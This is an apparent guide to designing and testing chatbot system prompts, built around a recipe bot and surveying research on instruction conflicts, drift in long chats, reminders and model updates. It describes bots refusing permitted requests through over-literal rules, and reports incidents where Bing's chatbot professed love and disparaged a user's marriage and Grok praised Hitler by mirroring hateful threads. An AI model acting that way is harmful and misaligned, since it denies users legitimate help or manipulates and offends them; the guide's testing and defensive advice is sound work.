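ℓ₀ + γ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀).

At γ = 1 this is the ordinary value. A higher γ favours pieces that the system prompt makes more likely, and a threshold excludes pieces to which the model assigns too low a probability. The table slightly overstates the gains because it shows the best configuration for each test. The method added only one to three points to the fully trained model. Mu and colleagues also saw little improvement with split-softmax, the attention boost from the 2024 drift experiments.

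### How newer models score

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between a system prompt and a single user message. Its authors work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems. On average, the models kept the developer's rule in 84.6% of cases, compared with a 96.6% success rate when nothing conflicted. GPT-5.4 kept it in 98.3% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.1% and Qwen 3 235B in 60.4%. Newer models have since overtaken these three, so a plain request that conflicts with a plain rule is probably no longer a common cause of failure for the strongest models.

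If a prompt bans the word "example", a user can ask for the word directly, or indirectly by innocently requesting "a couple of examples". Models did slightly worse on indirect requests, averaging 83.1% compared with 85.8% on direct ones, but Grok 4.20 dropped much more, from 96.3% to 86.3%. Most real conflicts are indirect, because users don't know what the prompt says.

Stating the rule more firmly and telling the model to ignore requests to drop it raised the average pass rate on direct requests from 78.3% to 93.2%. When the prompt also specified the exact wording of the refusal, the average fell to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. A reply now had to both keep the rule and use the scripted refusal to pass, so some of these models may have kept the rule but refused in their own words. This is a small example of crowding, because the extra instruction gave the models another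 way to fail.

Models find it harder to follow the system prompt when the user disagrees with it about the whole task than when they disagree about a word or a format. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the system prompt set one task and the user asked for another. Before extra training, six open models completed the system prompt's task exactly in only 9.7% to 55.0% of cases.

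### When the disagreement has a history

*IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studied how conflicts between the system prompt and the user combine with earlier turns. The conflicts were about format. For example, the system prompt asks for two labelled paragraphs in capitals, and the user wants one paragraph in lower case. The table shows how often three small open models followed the system prompt.

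| Model | No conflict, one turn | No conflict, several turns | Conflict, one turn | Conflict, several turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.0% | 75.1% | 31.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 85.6% | 27.7% | 25.8% |

Conflict with the prompt caused nearly all of the drop in scores, and adding a few earlier turns without conflict caused none. With both, the Qwen models did worse than with conflict alone, but Llama did better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because in some of the longer conversations only an earlier message contradicted the prompt, which is easier to handle than a contradiction in the latest message. A version of Llama specially trained to tell system text from user text scored 26.8% on conflicts in one turn and 12.6% over several, so it lost its advantage in longer conversations.

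Part of the reason seems to be that the bot imitates its own earlier replies. When Liu and colleagues replaced those replies with a neutral sentence, the models followed the system prompt more often. They followed it even more often when the earlier replies came from a conversation in which the user had never made the conflicting request.

The proposed method, IHDec, estimates how much the system prompt, the user's messages and the earlier replies each influence the next word piece. It removes each from the input and measures how far the model's probabilities shift. If a lower-ranked part has more influence than a higher-ranked one, IHDec adjusts the probabilities in favour of the higher-ranked part. This raised Llama's score on conflicts from 15.1% to 52.1% in single turns and from 31.2% to 50.7% over several turns. It also roughly doubled the time per word piece and lowered Qwen3 8B's score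 in single turns without conflict from 84.8% to 77.2%. One difficulty may be that a user's message often should have more influence than the system prompt. For example, the cook can decide whether the bot talks about pancakes or soup without violating the system prompt.

IHDec and guided decoding both need access to the model's probabilities at every step, so they are of little use to a website that rents its model. Anyone can write the ranking into the system prompt, but this worked unevenly. On conflicts over several turns, it raised Qwen3 4B from 23.1% to 30.3% but lowered Llama from 31.2% to 13.3%.

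Larger models can have the same trouble. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, then had the user ask for a reply in French. With one harmless exchange between the instruction and the request, the model stuck to English 61.7% of the time. With eight exchanges, it never stuck to English, although it could still identify the conflict almost perfectly when asked to look for one. This is an extreme case, and the same model did much better on a broader set of formatting rules.

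### When the bot should give in

All these tests count giving in to the user as a failure. That makes sense for measuring obedience, but a cook who asks for something else is often right.

Suppose the prompt says "never give more than one ingredient at a time", and a cook writes from the supermarket to ask what to buy. The rule is meant to help people who are measuring ingredients with sticky hands, but it would make this cook go round the shop once for flour and again for milk. The developer would surely want the bot to give the whole list, and didn't think of shoppers when writing the rule. A test that marks the list as a violation is measuring a gap in the prompt.

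Such gaps do more harm when a model follows rules more reliably. A model that follows the developer's rules 98% of the time will follow a thoughtless one just as often. A weaker model might have broken the rule by mistake and given the shopper the list.

To decide when the bot should keep a rule that the user wants dropped, the author can ask whom the rule protects. The cook can usually waive a rule that exists for their own convenience, such as one about units, the number of ingredients or a chatty tone. The bot should hold firm on a rule that protects someone else, or that protects the cook from a danger they may not see. A parent in a hurry, for example, can't waive a rule about allergies on behalf of a child. Some rules protect the developer, and these can be legitimate even when the reason isn't obvious. An English-only rule, for instance, may exist because the staff who review complaints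 read only English.

When the bot follows a rule instead of the user's request, it should say so. If a cook asks for French and the bot answers in English without explanation, the cook will think it is broken. Saying "I can only help in English" lets the cook know to look elsewhere. The bot should also answer urgent questions outside its scope. If the prompt limits it to the recipe and a cook asks what to do about a pan on fire, the prompt's author would want it to help.

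### A test grid for the recipe bot

The author can test crowding and conflict together by running each of the cook's requests with different numbers of rules in the prompt. Suppose the draft has a new rule: "Never say that a dish is safe for someone with an allergy; tell the cook to check the labels." Before running any tests, the author writes down the right answer to each of four messages.

| The cook writes | The right reply |
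| --- | --- |
| "Done, what's next?" | One ingredient |
| "Just send me the whole list" | The list, since the prompt allows it |
| "Give me the next three" | Three ingredients |
| "My son can't have nuts. This is safe for him, right?" | No promise of safety, and advice to check the labels |

When you write down the answer for "the next three," you find a gap in the draft. It allows one ingredient or all of them, so a chatbot that followed it literally would refuse to list three, even though it could list all fifteen.

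For the other side of the grid, the author makes three versions of the prompt, with five, 15 and 40 rules. The extra rules should be ones the site might plausibly add, about tone, units or brand names, and none should contradict the core rules. Shuffling the order between runs keeps a rule's position from being mistaken for the effect of the count. Fifty runs in each of the 12 cells make 600 replies, which might give these made-up pass rates for the right reply:

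| Rules in the prompt | What's next? | Whole list | Next three | Safe for my son? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 98% | 96% | 52% | 94% |
| 15 | 96% | 94% | 50% | 88% |
| 40 | 86% | 84% | 46% | 62% |

The bot fails the request for three ingredients about half the time no matter how short the prompt is, so deleting rules won't help, and the prompt has to tell the bot what to do with that request. The bot handles the allergy question well with five rules but badly with 40, so it makes sense to shorten the prompt before rewording the allergy rule. The difference between 94% and 88% may well be due to chance, since confirming a gap that small would take about 350 runs per cell.

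The checks need to include the right answers from the first table. According to *IF-RewardBench* (2026), when a user's request conflicts with the system prompt, model graders tend to prefer the reply that follows the user. A grader given only the conversation might rate the bot highly for reassuring the parent.

The author should then repeat the allergy question after eight ordinary exchanges, and again with less direct wording, such as "Great, my son will love these, he can never have anything with nuts in."

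## Repairing a prompt that fails in some conversations

The recipe bot fails in several different ways. It often refuses a request for the next three ingredients, gives impatient cooks too many ingredients at once, and follows its rule less reliably by the thirtieth reply. When the prompt has 40 rules, it tells a parent that a dish is safe for a child who can't have nuts. Adding a line to the system prompt is the easiest response to each failure, but it is the right one for only some of them.

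| Repair | Failure it suits | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reword or remove rules | The bot fails from the first reply, or whenever one particular situation comes up | An edit and a new test |
| Add sample dialogue | The author can recognise a good reply but can't easily describe it | More text before every reply |
| Insert reminders | The rule works early in a chat and fails later | Text throughout the chat, and a little programming |
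| Move the rule into code | Even rare failures do harm, and a program can recognise them | More programming and less flexibility |
| Change the model | Failures remain with a short, clear prompt | Testing everything again, and perhaps higher fees |

The repairs are ordered from least to most work, and the author can usually stop at the first one that works. The allergy rule is an exception because one wrong reassurance could put a child in hospital, so part of that rule belongs in code from the start.

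### Rewording and removing rules

Rewording is the right repair for the request for three ingredients, which the draft doesn't cover. Widening the existing sentence is better than adding a rule about three ingredients, because the next cook might ask for two, or for all the dry ingredients. The widened sentence could read, "If the cook asks for more than one ingredient, give what they ask for, then return to single ingredients." The prompt then covers more cases without an extra rule.

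Removing rules suits the allergy failure, which got worse as the prompt grew. Rules written after a single bad incident are good candidates for deletion. Anthropic explains that the old Claude Code prompt gave especially strong guidance to prevent worst cases such as deleted files, and that some of this guidance was wrong for a subset of requests. If the author stores each rule with the conversation that prompted it, they can easily check whether the rule is still needed by deleting it and running that conversation a few dozen times to see whether the problem comes back.

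Rewording a rule is less likely to help when the model follows it in the first reply but not in the thirtieth, because the wording is the same both times.

### Adding sample dialogue

A bot might correctly give an impatient cook one ingredient but add an apology and a remark about taking your time. The instruction "Be brisk but warm" could mean many things, whereas including two short example exchanges with a hurried cook in the prompt shows the tone directly.

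The main risk of including sample exchanges in a prompt is that the model will copy them. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes a sample in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. A parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog on it, and Claude replies that this is Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent Claude the same request, it gave almost the same answer word for word, including the axolotl. Copying is most likely when a request matches the sample exactly, so this test doesn't show how often it happens with other requests. The recipe bot's author can make copying easy to spot by writing the samples about a dish the site doesn't offer, such as rhubarb crumble, and searching the test replies for "rhubarb".

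Examples at the start of the input also get further from the next reply as the chat grows. *Retcon* (Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the conversation itself as a source of examples. The software measures some property of each earlier reply, then inserts an instruction just before that reply to produce exactly that property. It leaves the wording of the replies unchanged and puts the real instruction for the next reply at the end.

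For the recipe bot, the software would insert "give one ingredient" before each reply that gave one, and "give three ingredients" before the reply that listed flour, eggs and milk. The list would then be an example of following an instruction instead of breaking the rule.

Kogan and colleagues tested this on a chatbot for English learners, which had to reply at a requested level of difficulty on a six-step scale. With no other examples, the inserted instructions cut the mean squared error from 1.62 to 0.82, so the typical miss shrank from about 1.3 levels to 0.9. Adding example conversations lowered the mean squared error to 0.54 at best, compared with 0.66 for ordinary examples that each showed a single reply.

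The test covered one task on one Gemini model, with conversations the researchers had written in advance. The program that labelled the earlier replies also graded the new ones, which may have helped the method score well. A live chatbot would need to run such a program during every chat, and it is harder to write one that measures warmth than one that counts ingredients. Kogan and colleagues didn't test whether the method stops a bot from repeating its own mistakes, though that possibility seems a good reason to try it.

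### How much reminders help

A reminder repeats a rule close to where the model is writing. RECAP and SNOWBALL did something similar with the user's messages. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (September 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of reminders, covering 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each.

In each conversation, one model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and DeepSeek V4 Flash played the friend. The student was GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen 3.6 35B or a second copy of DeepSeek. The system prompt described either frequent or occasional symptoms, such as losing focus and interrupting people. The researchers ran 25 conversations for each combination of model, symptom level and type of reminder, including no reminder.

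To measure drift, they had all four models rate the student after every four turns, using 18 items from an observer questionnaire for adult ADHD symptoms. Each item scores from 0 to 3, so the total ranges from 0 to 54. The raters saw only the latest four turns, not the student's instructions. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student showed few of the symptoms in the prompt.

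The reminders came in three forms. The first repeated the whole description of the student. The second told the model in two sentences to remember the description in its system prompt. The third was a short correction written by a monitoring model, which compared the latest ratings with those from the first four turns and addressed whatever had changed.

Some conversations got reminders on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, the software sent up to five reminders, one each time the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. It always sent corrections the second way.

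| Reminder | Timing | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After detected drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole description | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole description | After detected drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Correction for the lapse | After detected drift | 18.9 | 87% |

None of the reminders stopped the drift. The percentages cover only the decline after turn 8, because no reminder came before then. Even with corrections, the score fell by almost 8 points over the whole conversation, about 6 of them by turn 8. An earlier reminder might have prevented some of that loss, but the study didn't test one.

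Sending reminders only after detecting drift had no clear overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule, even though it usually meant more reminders. The median was five reminders for the two-sentence version and four for the whole description, compared with three on the schedule. One likely reason is that a detector can react only once the behaviour has changed. A chatbot's author can therefore start with a fixed schedule and skip the monitoring.

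The effect of each reminder seems to have been short-lived. The software showed each reminder to the model for one reply and then removed it. On the fixed schedule, scores barely changed between ratings when a reminder came between them, but fell by about 5 points when none did, partly because of the steep early drop. In separate runs with five scheduled reminders instead of three, final scores were only slightly higher.

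The 87% comes from a part of the study that the researchers call exploratory. The same 18 items triggered the corrections, determined what the monitor corrected and measured the result, so the monitor may partly have steered the student towards a good score on the questionnaire. The corrections were also meant to restore the student's behaviour from the first four turns, whether or not that behaviour matched the description. Because the corrections never ran on a fixed schedule, the study can't separate the effect of their content from the effects of the timing and the extra information. No people took part as students or raters, and acting out symptoms is very different from handing out ingredients.

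*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tested rules more like the recipe bot's, such as answering in bullet points or never using a certain word. The conversations had 10, 25 or 50 exchanges. Five exchanges before the final question, the researchers planted a reply that broke the rule. Every reply before it followed the rule. From then on, a program checked each reply and triggered a repair whenever one broke the rule. The table shows how often the last reply followed the rule, averaged over the three conversation lengths.

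| Repair after a bad reply | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.7% | 46.4% |
| Repeat the instruction | 63.3% | 77.6% |
| Explain the mistake and repeat the instruction | 63.1% | 77.0% |
| Replace the bad reply with a corrected one | 63.6% | 52.4% |
| Explain, show a corrected reply and repeat the instruction | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Summarise the chat and repeat the instruction | 61.0% | 79.4% |
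| Change the model's attention | 41.0% | 83.1% |

Explaining the mistake worked no better than repeating the instruction, so corrections may not always beat plain reminders by as much as they did with the simulated students. For simple rules, repeating the rule may be enough.

Replacing the bad reply hardly helped the larger model, so distance from the instruction was probably a bigger problem there than the bad example. But in another of their experiments, Robinette and colleagues filled the whole history with replies that broke the rule, and all four models did much worse. Whether the earlier replies followed the rule mattered more than how often the instruction appeared. A reminder may be enough after one slip, but a long run of bad replies probably needs to be rewritten as well.

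The most elaborate written repair made the smaller model do worse, mostly on rules that banned words, because it kept repeating the banned words in the conversation. The change to attention, which is related to split-softmax, processes the instruction separately and gives it a fixed share of the attention weight. It produced the largest gain on one model but made the other give evasive answers. All the models in this study are old, and the instructions were in user messages, not a system prompt.

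### What reminders cost

The draft recipe prompt has about 70 words. If the software repeats it with every message and leaves the copies in the conversation, a chat of 30 exchanges will contain about 2,100 words of reminders, more than the bot's replies would total at 60 words each. Removing each copy after one reply, as in the study with the simulated students, keeps the copies from accumulating.

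Where a reminder goes also affects cost. Companies that sell access to models can store their processing of the start of a conversation and reuse it for the next request, as long as that text hasn't changed. Pydantic's *System reminders*, the guide to a tool that inserts reminders at set intervals, points out that adding one to the system prompt would discard this stored work every time. A reminder at the end of the conversation leaves it intact. Anthropic gives the same reason for allowing system messages partway through a conversation.

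A model can also mistake a reminder for the user's words. In the student experiment, the reminders were user messages that began with "System:". If a recipe bot gets a reminder like this after the cook's "done", it might reply, "Of course, I'll stick to one ingredient at a time!" The cook never saw the reminder, so the reply will confuse them. This reply would pass the usual check, so the author should read some of the replies that directly follow reminders.

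Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes the April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 in the company's chat app. They describe a "long_conversation_reminder" that Anthropic adds to the end of the user's message "to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations". Under these instructions, Claude should follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise carry on normally. Users can add text to their own messages and claim it comes from Anthropic, so Claude should also be cautious about such text when it encourages behaviour that conflicts with its values.

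That passage describes the reminder but doesn't quote it. Willison notes that crucial parts of the text Claude reads are still unpublished, so it is hard for outsiders to track changes to such wording.

The content of a reminder can do harm as well. UX Magazine's *The long conversation problem* describes users who found that Claude became critical, distant and suspicious once the reminder appeared. This is an opinion piece without data, and a line about ingredients is unlikely to have such an effect. But a reminder takes effect mid-conversation, when the exchange may be going well, so users are more likely to notice a change of tone than they would be at the start.

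### Moving a rule into code

The simplest way to enforce a rule in code is to check each reply before the cook sees it and ask the model for another if it breaks the rule. If 90% of replies pass and the attempts are independent, three attempts produce a passing reply 99.9% of the time. In a context where only 20% pass, three attempts succeed 49% of the time. Retrying therefore works much better when a failure comes from unlucky sampling than when the context makes most replies fail. The program also needs a fallback for when every attempt fails, such as a sentence it builds from the recipe: "Next, 300 millilitres of milk. Tell me when it's in."

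Checking takes time because the cook has to wait for a complete reply. A checker also makes the same mistakes in every chat, so one that misreads "buttermilk" will reject good replies.

The program can instead control what text the model receives. If the site stores the recipe as separate steps and sends only the current one, the bot can't recite the rest from its input. It might still guess that pancakes need eggs, and it could no longer tell a cook how much sugar to have ready. A "Show all ingredients" button has fewer drawbacks. The cook presses it, the program prints the list, and the model doesn't have to interpret a request like "just send me everything".

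Code can also keep track of standing requests from the user. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to recognise messages that should affect all later replies, such as "keep all future answers under 200 words". The software puts these messages in a separate block at the start of the input for every reply. It includes only those exchanges from the rest of the conversation that seem relevant to the latest question.

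Without the separate block, the system's score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. But that version may leave out old instructions altogether when the topic changes, so the scores don't show that a separate block is four times as good as an ordinary transcript. The approach still makes sense for a cook's nut allergy. The program stores the allergy once and includes it in every prompt, so the bot can still read it after an hour of conversation about icing.

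The rest of the allergy rule can go into code too. The page can show "Check the labels for allergens" beside every recipe, so the code doesn't need to detect who has an allergy. A second program can look for walnuts, marzipan and other nut products in replies to a cook who has mentioned nuts. That program will miss anything that isn't on its list, and the bot could still contradict the warning by calling a dish safe. The instruction should therefore stay in the prompt.

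### Changing the model

If failures remain after all this, the model may not be good enough at the task. The author can check this with little effort by running the failed conversations on two or three other models. Switching is more work, because every pass rate so far was measured on the old model. The new one may need a different format, may handle long lists of rules differently, and may not need some of the old repairs.

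Someone who runs an open model can also alter it, for example by training it on pairs of better and worse replies to conflicts with the system prompt. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that instead attaches a small component to the unchanged model. The component takes the instruction as input and adjusts the model's internal activations as the model generates text, and the developer can set the strength of the adjustment. The component is trained to imitate guided decoding but needs only one pass through the model for each word piece, while guided decoding needs two.

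In a ten-exchange test, the model had to keep expressing a given concept in its replies, and two other models graded how well it did, from 0 to 2.

| Method | First reply | Second reply | Tenth reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written instruction, given once | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DIAL, no written instruction | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |

With no instruction, the score was 0.16, so the written instruction had almost no effect by the tenth reply. *DIAL* kept more of its effect but still lost over half, although it acted throughout every reply. It was trained only on single replies. The effect of a version trained partly on inputs that included unrelated earlier conversation stayed fairly steady over the ten exchanges.

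Repeating the written instruction in every user message gave a score of 1.27 at the tenth reply, well above the 0.69 for the original DIAL alone. Combining the two gave 1.62. These results come from a small open model, but they are encouraging for a website that rents its model, since it can repeat an instruction even if it can't alter the model.

### One repair from failure to re-test

In the made-up drift test, the bot failed early with impatient cooks and later with everybody. The author starts by reading thirty of the failed third replies to impatient cooks. In most of them, the cook has written "hurry up" and the bot gives the next two ingredients "to save time". This is reasonable under a prompt that doesn't mention cooks in a hurry, so the author adds a line: "If the cook is in a hurry, use fewer words, but still give one ingredient."

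For each version of the prompt, the author runs 150 new conversations with each kind of simulated cook, which is enough to detect a rise in the pass rate from 84% to 94%. Replaying old histories wouldn't be enough, because a bot that behaves better at the third reply should leave fewer bad examples for the thirtieth. On copies of the conversations, the author also tests a request for the whole list just after the tenth reply. The results might look like this:

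| Version | Third reply, impatient | Thirtieth reply, patient | Thirtieth reply, impatient | Whole list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | 84% | 86% | 71% | 94% |
| New line | 94% | 87% | 80% | 94% |
| New line and short reminder | 94% | 95% | 92% | 70% |
| New line and fuller reminder | 94% | 94% | 91% | 93% |

The new line fixes most of the early problem and some of the late one. But patient cooks, who never tell the bot to hurry, still get worse replies at the end. The rule has less effect as their conversations go on, so the author tries a reminder. Before every fifth reply, the software adds the system message "Give one ingredient at a time."

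The short reminder fixes the thirtieth reply, but now the bot often refuses to give the whole list when the cook asks for it, even though the system prompt allows this. The reminder comes after the system prompt, so the bot follows it instead of the exception there. The author changes the reminder to "Give one ingredient at a time, unless the cook asks for more", and the refusals nearly disappear.

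A test that used only "done, what's next?" would have favoured the short reminder, which scores one point higher in both columns for the thirtieth reply. With 150 conversations, that difference is far too small to be meaningful.

The author then runs the scripts and profiles set aside earlier and looks for odd remarks in the replies that follow reminders. About one impatient cook in eleven still gets an extra ingredient at the thirtieth reply. The author could add a checker to catch those replies, but it would slow down every chat, and an extra ingredient is only a nuisance. The author can reasonably leave that failure alone and spend the programming time on the allergy warning.

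## Testing again after changes and watching the chatbot in use

Suppose the recipe site releases its repaired bot with an estimated pass rate of 90%. That estimate applies only to the current prompt, model and mix of cooks, and all three will change. The author will edit the prompt again, and the model's supplier will update or retire the model.

A change in which cooks use the bot is the easiest to overlook. The 90% figure for R is based on the assumption that 70% of messages confirm a step, 20% ask a question and 10% ask for the whole list. If a newspaper recommends the site to experienced bakers, the proportions might become 50%, 20% and 30%. R would then fall to about 83%, even though the bot handles each kind of message as well as before.

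### When the model changes

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested how model updates affect prompts. They gave each of five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family four different prompts for labeling online comments and programmers' discussions as toxic or non-toxic. They compared accuracy before and after every possible update from an older model to a newer one, and it fell in 58.8% of the 80 comparisons.

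One of these updates did happen silently. Developers who requested "gpt-3.5-turbo" first got a version from March 2023 and later, under the same name, a version from June. On the online comments, the update lowered the accuracy of the simplest prompt from 76.7% to 67.1% and raised the accuracy of a prompt with two examples from 73.3% to 77.4%. A developer who compared the two prompts in the spring would have chosen the simplest one, which was the less accurate of the two after the update.

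Of the updates that raised the average, 87.9% also changed at least one answer from right to wrong. On the programmers' discussions, 90% of the newly wrong answers concerned toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend tracking groups of similar cases, because single answers change too often and the overall average doesn't show which kinds of cases got worse.

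Accuracy is a poor measure for the online comments, since only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic. A program that labeled every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any of the models scored with any of the prompts. The models are also obsolete, and the study didn't test conversations. But the study does show that an update can improve results with one prompt and worsen them with another, so a new model that is reported to be better in general may still do worse with a particular prompt.

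If a provider offers dated model versions, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, a developer can avoid silent updates by requesting one, but only until the provider retires it. Finished chatbots also change while keeping the same name. For example, OpenAI reran its safety tests on ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to compare the 15 August 2025 version with the 3 October version.

A new model may also need a different prompt. According to notes that Willison published in July 2026, long lists of bans can make the latest models' results worse. The recipe bot's author should therefore test the new model with both the old prompt and a shortened one. If the author tested it with only the shortened prompt, it would be hard to tell whether the new model or the new prompt had made the results worse.

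### When one model takes over another's conversation

If the site switches models at noon, some cooks will be partway through a conversation, and the new model will continue from replies the old one wrote. The same thing happens when a service sends some messages to a cheaper model, or to a backup when the usual model is unavailable.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect with nine models. For every pair of models, they had one write every reply except the last and the other write the last one, then compared the result with the same conversation written entirely by the second model. They tested each pair on 200 conversations from each of two tests.

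In one test, the user added rules over three turns, and the last reply had to follow them all. Some of the largest changes were:

| Earlier replies by | Last reply by | Change in pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | +13.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | +9.6 points |
| GPT-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −7.6 points |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | −6.1 points |

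Of the 72 switches, 18 had a statistically significant effect, compared with about four expected by chance. A weak model often did better when taking over from a strong one, probably because the earlier replies gave it examples of a format that followed the rules.

In the other test, models answered ten questions about a passage that stayed in the conversation throughout. Switching models still changed scores by up to about four points. Khraishi and colleagues think the new model sometimes relied on the previous model's answers when it should have used the passage.

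How well a model coped with other models' replies in one test only weakly predicted how well it coped in the other (the correlation was about 0.2), so developers have to test a switch of models on their own chatbot's conversations. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying past conversations through the new model before an upgrade, recording which model wrote each reply, and watching the first replies after a switch.

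An ordinary replay of stored chats on a new model also tests a takeover, because the old model wrote the earlier replies. The author also needs new conversations in which the new model writes every reply. If the site lets open conversations finish on the old model, the new conversations are enough.

### Accepting or rejecting a new version

The author can compare two versions on the same stored conversations, or on new ones with the same simulated cooks and recipes. Suppose that 300 such conversations, each with a single pass or fail, give these made-up results:

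| | New version passes | New version fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version passes | 252 | 9 (newly broken) |
| Old version fails | 24 (fixed) | 15 |

The pass rate rises from 87% to 92%. Only the 33 conversations whose result changed help to compare the versions. Of these, 24 went from failing to passing and 9 went from passing to failing. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about 1 to 9 percentage points.

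The new version looks better, but the author should also sort the changes by situation:

| What the conversation tests | Conversations | Fixed | Newly broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving the next step | 120 | 14 | 2 |
| Answering a question | 80 | 7 | 1 |
| Giving the whole list | 60 | 3 | 1 |
| Allergies | 40 | 0 | 5 |

Five of the nine newly broken conversations are about allergies, and the new version fixed no allergy conversations. This could be chance, because random sampling changes some results even when the bot stays the same. If every conversation had a 90% chance of passing, running an unchanged bot twice would appear to fix about 27 of the 300 and break another 27. So the author reruns each of the 40 allergy conversations 20 times with each version. If the old version wrongly promises safety twice in 800 runs and the new one does so 60 times, the author should reject the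 new version despite its better average.

A reasonable rule, written down before the test, is to accept the new version if:

1. The confidence interval for the overall change lies above zero. If the provider is about to retire the old model, the author may have to allow a small loss, but should set the limit in advance.
2. No situation has clearly more broken cases than fixed ones after reruns.
3. Failures that could hurt someone are no more frequent than before.
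4. The site can return to the old version quickly, if it still exists.

### Claude Code's brevity instruction

A rule like this catches only problems that the tests cover. In April 2026, Anthropic withdrew an instruction from Claude Code after four days. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company had added the instruction to the system prompt because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. It limited text between tool uses to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

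Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, and the line went live on 16 April. After users complained about Claude Code, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Drops that small are easy to miss because detecting them takes many runs. Detecting a fall from 95% to 92%, for example, takes about 1,050 independent runs per version.

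The prompt caused the loss of quality, although the wordiness came from the model. According to Anthropic, the line lowered quality in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might not have revealed the problem.

Some of the complaints had another cause, a bug in how the software handled the conversational context. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's older working notes once. Instead, it kept deleting them at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. The equivalent test for the recipe bot is a conversation in which a cook leaves dough to rise and comes back two hours later.

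Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning in March. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to release changes gradually if they might make Claude less capable.

### Bing's long sessions

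Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users in February 2023. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the model received the user's message, recent conversation, search results and a system prompt, which the company called a "metaprompt". This prompt was meant to keep the bot's behaviour in line with Microsoft's principles and users' expectations.

The conversation could override these instructions. Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, describes a two-hour chat in which he asked the bot about its "shadow self" and encouraged it to answer without a filter. After about an hour, it declared its love for him, and later insisted that he didn't love his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and links, which would have passed a test that checked only that answer, but then it went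 back to declaring its love.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the chatbot's first week, reports that chats of 15 or more questions could make the bot repeat itself or reply in the wrong tone. Microsoft thought that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone.

Microsoft had tested the bot before release, including with people who tried to make it misbehave. But Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that most test conversations were shorter and more focused than his, and that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That is hard to accept, because Fortune (2023) reports that months earlier a previous version had told a user in India that they were "irrelevant and doomed". Either this evidence didn't reach the right people or they didn't act on it.

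In a follow-up post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited chats to five exchanges, after which the user had to clear the conversation and start again. It soon raised the limit to six. Microsoft also reported in the post that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. A random sample of 100 chats may contain none that long, so testers have to look for them. By April, Microsoft was also using simulated conversations, graded by GPT-4, to measure harmful content.

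Microsoft didn't explain how much of the behaviour came from the metaprompt and how much from the model's training. The limit helped in either case because it kept the conversation history short. But it is a crude fix, because a recipe bot limited to five exchanges might cut users off before they start cooking.

### Grok and the tone of the thread

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update on 7 July had accidentally brought back some old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours.

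xAI blamed three of the lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put matching the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, ahead of answering responsibly.

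The instruction about tone would look harmless in most prompts. An author might tell the recipe bot to match the cook's tone, which would work well with cheerful cooks but badly with someone who swears at the bot or makes racist jokes about the food. To test an instruction like this, the author needs conversations in which somebody has already set a bad tone.

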